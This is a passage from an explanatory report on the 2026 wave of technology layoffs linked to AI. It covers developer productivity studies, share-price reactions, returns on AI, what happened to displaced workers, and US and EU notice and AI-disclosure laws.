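Reviewing the code was harder to speed up. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. With less human review, the steady rate of reversals is only partly reassuring, because it doesn't count faults that nobody has noticed yet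 or code that works but will be hard to maintain.

This company apparently did not use the gain to cut staff. Total pull requests grew faster than pull requests per developer, which implies that the number of developers submitting changes rose by about half.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for people using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. The last column divides 100 by the increase to show how many developers could match the old output of 100, if that measure were the right one.

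| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) | Developers needed to match the old output of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 6 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 | 36 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 40 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 67 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 | 77 |

The 180% rise in commits would seem to justify dismissing almost two-thirds of a programming team, but the 30% rise in releases would justify dismissing fewer than a quarter. Releases are closer to what customers get, but they are also an imperfect measure because each one may now contain more. The data come mostly from public projects, so the results may differ for software that companies write for internal use.

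More software does not necessarily bring more customers, either. Demirer and colleagues found that developers were releasing more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four app marketplaces they examined.

### Why twice the code does not mean half the staff

Suppose a new feature takes a team 100 hours: 40 to write the code, 20 to review it, 20 to test and release it, and 20 to decide what to build. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes 80 hours, and eight people can do the work of ten. If AI wrote the code instantly, the team would still need six.

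The saving is smaller if AI makes another step slower. If reviewers need 30 hours instead of 20 because they are reading code that no colleague wrote, the feature takes 90 hours and the team needs nine people. This is realistic because He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes of similar size to get from the first human review to acceptance.

Demirer and colleagues express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can stand in for another. They estimate it at 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people to check and release it. In a simple version with one stage and equal weights, output is

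output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where all three quantities start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. With unlimited code, the company could cut the human work at the next stage by about a fifth and still match its old output. Any deeper cut would reduce it. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

This helps explain why Meta's code changes rose so much faster than its output of new features. It also suggests that layoffs can worsen the bottleneck, because dismissing experienced engineers removes people who could have reviewed the code.

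The bottleneck may ease as AI improves at testing and review. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers were already checking 84% of changes by the end of the study period. If these reviewers become reliable enough to replace human review, companies could manage with fewer engineers than these estimates imply. Both studies rely on data that end in the first half of 2026, so they offer little evidence about tools released later in the year.

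### How investors reacted

In a July 2026 analysis, the Financial Times found that companies naming AI as a factor in their layoffs trailed the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy share index, by almost 10% over the next 30 trading days (about six weeks). Companies that gave other reasons trailed it by about 4%, according to *Tech's Layoff Wave Is a Hiring Problem Wearing an AI Costume* (Flanagan, 2026).

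Investors' immediate reactions were mixed. Shares in Cisco and Block rose sharply after they announced cuts, though Cisco had also just reported record revenue. But fewer than half of the past year's announcements lifted a company's shares the next day, according to a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times (2026). Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied five years of announcements by US public companies and found that the average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero. The reaction was negative or near zero in more than half of the cases, according to Ma's *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (2026).

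CNBC followed 23 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that had linked layoffs to AI. On 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25% on average, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). These figures are only weak evidence that the cuts hurt share prices. The average leaves out the other ten companies, and if those had gained about 33% on average, the group as a whole would have broken even. And if each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 of 23 would fall about one time in three.

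A fall in a company's share price after a layoff doesn't show that the layoff caused it. Many of the companies cutting jobs make software, and The Irish Times reports that investors had already been selling software shares in 2026 because they feared AI would damage the business. If a software company's shares lag the Nasdaq by 10% after a layoff, while those of similar companies that kept their staff lag by 8%, the layoff could explain at most two points of the difference. When several companies cut jobs in the same month, one market slump can also lower all their share prices, so a dozen falls may be much weaker evidence than they seem.

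Financial trouble could also cause both the layoffs and the fall in share prices. Goldman Sachs found that shares fell about 2% on average after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring. It also found that the companies making cuts had weaker profit growth and faster growth in debt and interest costs than others in their industry, according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*. Investors may have been reacting to those problems, which a layoff can draw attention to.

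The gap of about six percentage points between the two groups in the Financial Times analysis is more useful than the 10% figure, because both groups laid people off. But the groups probably contained different kinds of company. Amazon and Microsoft denied that AI was behind their cuts, so the group that did better may have included more large, profitable businesses. A fairer comparison would match companies across the two groups by size, industry and growth rate.

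Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, told the Financial Times that he thinks companies announced many of the cuts to "impress" investors. If so, they do not seem to have succeeded on average.

### Returns on AI at companies that cut jobs

Share prices six weeks after a layoff reflect investors' expectations rather than the company's results. A May Fortune article, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), reported that layoffs driven by automation were failing to generate returns. The article was based on a survey about results by Gartner, a research and advisory firm.

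Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce. These cuts were nearly equally common among companies whose executives reported a high return on the technology, a modest return or a loss.

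If layoffs were the main way to profit from AI, the companies with high returns should have made them more often. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst who worked on the study, said job cuts "may create budget room, but they do not create return". She said the companies with the best results invested in skills and used AI to make their employees more productive.

The survey's finding is weaker than Fortune's headline. The survey found no link between cutting jobs and getting a higher return on AI, but it did not find that the layoffs lost money. Executives were judging their own projects, and a project's return can look poor in its first year because the company is still paying to set it up. About four in five companies cut staff, which left few companies without layoffs for comparison.

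The survey can show only a limited amount about 2026 because of the size and timing of the cuts it covered. The average reduction was between 1% and 15%, according to CIO's *AI-driven layoffs aren't making business sense* (2026), and Poitevin told Angelo that the layoffs looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". Block, by contrast, removed more than 40% of its jobs. Executives also answered the survey before the large cuts at Amazon, Meta, Block and most of the other companies.

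Ma's research suggests how layoffs might reduce the return on AI. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers. Employees' opinions of AI became much more negative after their company announced AI-related layoffs, and companies where employees viewed AI more favourably tended to be more productive. People who expect a tool to cost them their job have little reason to learn it well or show colleagues how to use it.

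Unhappy staff may be a result of low productivity rather than its cause, since a struggling company may have both. Low returns are also common whether or not a company lays people off. Ma cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies.

### Klarna and other reversals

The best-known reversal predates the 2026 layoffs and was only partial. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

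But Klarna kept the AI assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the company changed course. Klarna had concluded that it needed some people for the cases AI handled badly, not that automation had failed.

Meta has asked some engineers to lead teams again. This corrects a decision about how to organize teams, but it does not show that Meta is rehiring people it laid off.

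Few other cases are well documented, despite many predictions. In March, LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026) reported that experts expected companies to reverse some AI-driven cuts after replacing people too early with unproven systems. The headline of ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* also says that companies keep regretting the cuts, but the article reports the Gartner survey, which measured returns, not regret or rehiring.

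Companies may have reversed more cuts than is publicly known, because they have little reason to announce it. A company can reverse a cut by giving the work to a contractor or advertising the old job under a new title. Reversals should appear first in customer service, where customers complain quickly if the answers get worse. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Financial Times that more boards were ordering managers to automate large parts of customer service. In software development, a company might not discover for a year or more that it had dismissed the only people who understood an important system.

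### What the companies reply, and how long a fair test would take

Companies' answers to these doubts depend on why they say they cut jobs. Block says it is releasing products faster with about half the staff. Amazon and Microsoft say AI was not the reason for their layoffs, so by their account a poor return on AI would not make those layoffs a mistake. Flanagan suggests the two companies distanced their layoffs from AI because investors disliked that explanation. Amazon cannot initially have been responding to the Financial Times analysis, since Andy Jassy first played down AI's part in October 2025, nine months before it came out.

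Other companies say the return will come from investing the savings. Atlassian said it cut 1,600 roles partly to fund more investment in AI. The Irish Times reports that Autodesk, which makes design software, announced 1,000 job cuts in January, mostly in sales, and said it was moving investment towards AI. Whether these cuts pay off depends on how well the two companies' new products sell, which has little to do with how much each remaining employee produces.

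Managers' confidence is a poor guide to the outcome. Ma and his colleagues analysed managers' comments on AI in about 10,000 calls with investors. The comments were consistently optimistic, but their tone had no significant relationship with productivity.

A fair test would probably take at least two years from the date of a layoff. Severance costs distort the first few months of results, and employees need time to learn the AI tools. The developers He and colleagues followed took ten months to double their output, even with unlimited access to AI and no large layoff to disrupt their work. At Meta, the first full year without the main severance charge will end in June 2027. A second year, to June 2028, would give more time for outages, lost customers and rehiring to show up. If the purpose of a layoff was to help pay for data centres, the test will take longer, because the company expects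 to earn money from them over many years.

Companies that made cuts should be compared with similar companies that kept their staff, but there may be few of those left if most of an industry makes cuts. Even successful cuts might then do little for profits, because competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers. For example, if layoffs reduce a company's costs from $90 million to $85 million while its revenue stays at $100 million, its profit rises from $10 million to $15 million. If its competitors make the same cuts and they all lower their prices by 5% to win customers, the company's revenue falls to $95 million and its profit returns to $10 million.

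## What happened to the people laid off, and what the law requires

About two-thirds of Americans who lost a long-held job between 2023 and 2025 were working again by January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). But about half of those who went from one full-time job to another earned less than before. The survey is the best official evidence on what follows a layoff, though it was conducted too early to include most people who lost technology jobs in 2026.

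US law entitles many laid-off workers to 60 days' notice, but federal rules do not require employers to explain why they are cutting the jobs. New York, California and Connecticut have adopted rules for asking employers whether AI or automation was a cause, and a similar bill is pending in Congress.

### Who was working again

The main results cover 3.3 million people who had held their job for at least three years and lost it because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position.

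| Group | Share working in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| All | 66.1% |
| Ages 25 to 54 | 72.9% |
| Ages 55 to 64 | 57.3% |
| Ages 65 and over | 38.6% |
| Lost a job in the information industry | 76.8% |
| Lost a sales or office job | 69.2% |
| Lost a management or professional job | 65.3% |

Age mattered much more than occupation. The rates for the main occupational groups were too close for the differences to mean much. Some of the older people had presumably retired, but not all by choice.

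People from the information industry did better than average, and their rate had risen since the previous survey two years earlier. This is mildly good news for technology workers, though the information industry only roughly matches the technology sector. The share who were unemployed rose to 20.4% among people who had lost professional jobs, a group that includes software developers as well as teachers and nurses.

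About 10% of displaced workers in the Pacific states, which include California and Washington, were unemployed, the lowest share of any region. But about 21% had stopped looking for work, one of the highest shares, so the low unemployment figure is less encouraging than it seems.

### Longer searches and lower pay

The survey's re-employment rates do not show how long people searched. Someone who lost a job in January 2023 had three years to find another before the survey, while someone laid off in December 2025 had a few weeks.

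Displaced technology workers take about a month longer to find a job and lose more than 3% of their real earnings when they do, according to Goldman Sachs research reported in AllMind AI's *Goldman Sachs' blunt warning to laid-off tech workers*. *AI Layoffs 2026* describes the group more narrowly, as people from technology roles that AI has disrupted, and compares them with people laid off from more stable work. For someone who earned $150,000 a year, an extra month without pay costs $12,500 and a 3% pay cut costs $4,500 a year, so it takes almost three years for the pay cut to cost as much as the longer search.

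Goldman Sachs attributes the lower pay to occupational downgrading, or taking a job that requires less skill than the old one. Individual changes in pay can also differ widely from the average loss of 3%. In the government survey, which covers all industries, 49% of those who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier.

Technology workers seem to have had an easier time in 2022. Fortune (2022) reported an analysis by Revelio Labs, a firm that studies online career profiles, in which 72% of laid-off technology workers had a new job within three months and 52% earned more in it. In a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 79% found work within three months, but the survey included only people who had started a new job, so it left out everyone still searching.

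Many technology workers have also left the industry. Revelio Labs (2025) found that about half of those changing jobs before mid-2022 left the industry, rising to more than 60% by mid-2023. These figures include people who resigned, and those who left the industry may still do the same kind of work.

Slow hiring in 2026 made it harder for everyone to find work. Revelio Labs' *RPLS Jobs Report* (2026) described a "low-hire, low-fire environment" in January, when few employers were dismissing or recruiting people. The interviews with former Amazon employees that Mares (2026) retells in *Inteligența artificială schimbă radical piața muncii* are consistent with this. Some had sent hundreds of applications without an answer. After three months, one man found a lower-paid job at a smaller health-technology company, and an engineer accepted a lower salary to join an AI firm. These are individual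 cases, and people still searching may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

### Workers whose visas depend on their job

Losing a job is riskier for people on an H-1B visa, which lets an American employer hire a foreign specialist. During the 2022 layoffs, SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, noted that these workers faced a deadline to find another employer willing to sponsor them. They usually have 60 days after the job ends, or less if their permission to stay runs out sooner. Those who miss the deadline generally have to leave the country or switch to another immigration status.

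Sixty days is short for a job search. Even in 2022, 28% of the laid-off technology workers in Revelio's analysis had not found a job within three months. A visa holder has to find one faster, and only among employers willing to do the visa paperwork.

The form of severance also affects how long a person has before the visa deadline. If an employer keeps somebody on the payroll through a 60-day notice period, the countdown to the deadline generally starts when that period ends. A lump sum paid on the last day does not delay the countdown.

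Layoff trackers do not publish separate figures for visa holders, so the number affected in 2026 is unknown. The official survey covers only people living in the United States, so it would miss many of the visa holders who fared worst.

### How much hiring AI companies could offset

AI has also created jobs, but they are mostly different from the ones lost. In July 2025, advertisements for machine-learning engineers were 59% above their January 2020 level, while those for software engineers were 49% below theirs, according to figures from the job site Indeed quoted by the recruiting-software company Pin.

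Those percentages do not cancel out, because software engineering is a much larger occupation. If employers had advertised 1,000 software jobs and 100 machine-learning jobs in 2020, they would now be advertising 510 and 159, a loss of 490 openings against a gain of 59.

Pin also cites a LinkedIn count of 639,000 new AI-related openings in the United States between 2023 and 2025. That is more than the roughly 538,000 layoffs Layoffs.fyi recorded worldwide in those three years. But openings don't always lead to hires, and many of these jobs are probably at banks, hospitals and other employers that use AI rather than develop it.

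The companies that build the leading AI models could absorb only a small share of the people laid off. If one of them grew from 5,000 employees to 10,000 and filled the new jobs only with laid-off technology workers, it would hire 2.5% of the people in TrueUp's October total. In practice it would also hire new graduates, researchers and people who chose to leave other jobs.

### What the WARN Act requires

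The main federal law on mass layoffs, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, requires employers to give advance notice. It does not require severance or restrict an employer's right to cut jobs. Some states have stricter versions. The federal and California thresholds below come from *SB 951* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) gives the size of employer that New York's law covers.

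| | Federal law | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more full-time employees | 75 or more employees, including part-time | 50 or more employees |
| Layoffs covered | 50 to 499 people if they are at least 33% of a site's full-time staff, or 500 or more | 50 or more people at a site | 25 or more people if they are at least 33% of a site's staff, or 250 or more |
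| Notice | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |

All three laws normally count layoffs over a 30-day period, and all three also cover closures.

If enough people at one site are losing their jobs, the federal law requires the employer to notify them or their union, the state and the local government in writing. The notice must include the date the jobs will end, whether the layoff is permanent and the name of someone to contact. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

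Many companies tell people to stop working immediately but keep paying them until the notice period ends. Amazon's October 2025 notice to Washington state listed departure dates starting 90 days after the announcement.

The law allows shorter notice after a natural disaster or when business circumstances change in a way the employer could not reasonably have foreseen. A failing company may also delay notice of a closure while it seeks money that could keep the site open. These exceptions would be hard to apply to most of the 2026 technology layoffs, because profitable companies had planned them for months.

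A more important gap in federal law concerns the size of the layoff. A company can lay off 499 people at an office of 10,000 without having to give notice under federal law, because they are fewer than 500 and only about 5% of the staff. California would require notice for the same layoff.

Small rounds of layoffs can also fall outside the notice requirement. The federal law adds together rounds at one site within 90 days unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. Suppose a large company has an office of 120 people and lays off 30 of them in January, 30 in May and 30 in September. Each round is below the minimum of 50, and they are too far apart to be added together, so nobody is entitled to notice even though the office loses three-quarters of its staff.

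Layoffs of fewer than 50 people have become common. Fortune reported in December 2025 that, in some of the data used by Glassdoor, they had risen from well under half of all layoffs in the mid-2010s to more than half. Companies may have motives other than avoiding the notice requirement, since small rounds also attract less publicity and let managers adjust as they go.

For these reasons, official notices undercount layoffs. Revelio Labs counted 33,200 people in notices in January 2026, less than a third of the job cuts that Challenger recorded that month. The United States also has no national database of notices. According to Boing Boing's *Site tracks significant U.S. layoffs*, each state keeps its own list, Arkansas keeps its notices confidential, and five other states publish no usable list.

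It is unclear whether notice helps people find work sooner. In the government survey, 45% of long-serving workers had received written notice, and their re-employment rate did not differ significantly from that of workers who had not. However, notice is more common when a whole site closes, which leaves many people looking for similar jobs in the same place at once. Notice also gives workers two more months of pay, which the re-employment rate does not measure.

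### Consultation in the European Union

A 1998 European Union directive on collective redundancies requires an employer considering large layoffs to consult workers' representatives in good time and try to reach an agreement. The talks must cover ways to avoid dismissals, reduce their number or soften their effects, for instance by retraining people. If the two sides cannot agree, the employer can still go ahead with the layoffs.

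The thresholds are much lower than in the United States. Each member country chooses between two methods of counting. The first requires consultation over at least 30 dismissals within 30 days at a workplace with at least 300 employees, with lower numbers for smaller workplaces. The second requires consultation over at least 20 dismissals within 90 days at a workplace of any size. An employer could therefore have to consult over 30 dismissals at an office of 1,000 people, whereas US federal law would not require notice for fewer than 330.

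The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days later. Because of this procedure, companies in Ireland describe jobs as "at risk" when they announce cuts.

The duty to consult applies even if a parent company in another country made the decision, as at Oracle's Romanian subsidiaries. But consultation may come too late to change much. If a former Oracle employee is right that managers had drawn up the list of names by spring, there may have been little left to negotiate when the company announced the dismissals in June.

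European employers also have to give the representatives written reasons for the layoffs. A union can then ask which tasks AI has taken over. The employer does not have to publish the answer, so this procedure does not produce national figures on AI and layoffs.

### New York's question about automation

New York was the first American state to ask employers about AI on layoff notices. In March 2025, its labour department added a checkbox for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

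More than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) also reported no notices citing AI.

The result is doubtful. Companies were supposed to answer yes if technology contributed, even if it was not the main cause. If it had contributed at one in twenty of those companies, about eight should have said yes. Meanwhile, employers nationwide were publicly blaming AI for tens of thousands of job cuts.

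Some of the difference may come from which companies have large offices in New York. The notices also miss small layoffs, such as the 12 nursing jobs at Montefiore. But employers have little reason to tick the box, because doing so draws questions from reporters and unions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

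New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a bill introduced in January 2026, would write the disclosure into the state's WARN law. The legislature has also passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act. According to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), it would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many people they displaced because of AI, how many vacancies they left unfilled and how many jobs they created. Lawmakers were still pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

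### California's more detailed notice

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a more specific law, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. The law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer must then state how many layoffs were due to the technology, which occupations and locations were affected, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of system it is. The state will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

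Earlier versions went much further, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) and the committee's analysis show.

| | Earlier versions | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 90 days, later 60 | 60 days |
| Smallest layoff covered | 25 workers or 25% of the workforce, later 50 workers | 50 employees |
| Permanent end to hiring for a job because of AI | Employer must notify the state | State must study the subject by 2028 |
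| First claim on other jobs at the company | Yes, at employers with more than 100 workers | No |
| Name of the company that made or sold the AI system | Required | Not required |

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties. A Silicon Valley business group objected that an AI-related layoff would bring more duties than an equally large one made for economic reasons. The final version addresses part of that objection, since it leaves the existing coverage, notice period and penalties unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's summary, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

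The start date is uncertain. Giella gives July 2027, but the text does not specify a date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they are enacted.

The wording will exclude many layoffs that the press has linked to AI. If Meta cut jobs to offset the cost of data centres, AI did not replace or automate those jobs, so Meta would not have to report them. Block might have to report some of its cuts. California's total should therefore be closer than Challenger's to the number of jobs that AI has taken over, provided employers answer honestly.

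A Connecticut law, in force since October, also requires employers to state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

### The Clarity Act and other bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act on 5 November 2025. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), shows that the Senate referred it to the committee responsible for labour. The bill was still in committee around the start of September 2026, according to the bill-tracking site PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Three representatives introduced a House version in June. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

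According to Fox News, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report quarterly on layoffs, hires and unfilled positions linked to AI. The Department of Labor would publish the results. The data on unfilled positions matters because the best evidence that AI affects young workers is of reduced hiring, which layoff notices do not record.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* lists the Clarity Act as one of six bills on AI and jobs that members of Congress introduced in the year to mid-March 2026. Others followed, including an April bill that would make disclosure voluntary, according to Congress Docket's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions about AI to existing federal surveys instead, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce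 impacts* (2026).

### Whether employers can give a useful answer

Supporters of disclosure argue that governments cannot plan retraining or unemployment support without knowing which jobs AI is removing. "Good policy starts with good data," Senator Mark Warner said in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). Eloise Gómez Reyes, who wrote the California law, said that without that information the state could respond only after people had lost their livelihoods. A standard question would also be better than trackers' attempts to interpret press releases.

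One objection is that employers often cannot separate AI from other causes. Suppose 100 support workers handle 10,000 cases a week. The company loses a fifth of its customers, which cuts cases to 8,000, and an AI agent then takes over a quarter of those. The remaining 6,000 cases need 60 workers, so the company lays off 40. AI took over 2,000 cases, or the work of 20 people. But if the AI agent had arrived before the customers left, it would have taken over 2,500 cases, or the work of 25 people, so either number is defensible.

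The problem is manageable in this example because AI clearly caused a substantial part of the layoff under either method. It is much harder at a company like Amazon, which cut jobs across many departments while reorganizing its management, so no single measure of work would show what AI contributed.

The bigger problem is probably that companies would answer strategically. The California committee's analysis cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a job-search site. The survey found that 59% of companies emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The same company might exaggerate AI's role to investors but deny it on a government form, where answering yes brings extra paperwork and unwelcome attention. Disclosure could then turn an overcount of AI-related layoffs into an undercount.

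California's questions are harder to evade than New York's checkbox once an employer admits that AI was a cause, because employees can compare the list of automated tasks with the work they did. But an employer can avoid giving the list by deciding that AI's part was not substantial, and the law adds no specific penalty if that judgment is wrong. The confidential surveys that Banks and Hickenlooper propose would give companies less reason to give misleading answers, but people losing their jobs would still not learn from them whether AI was the reason.
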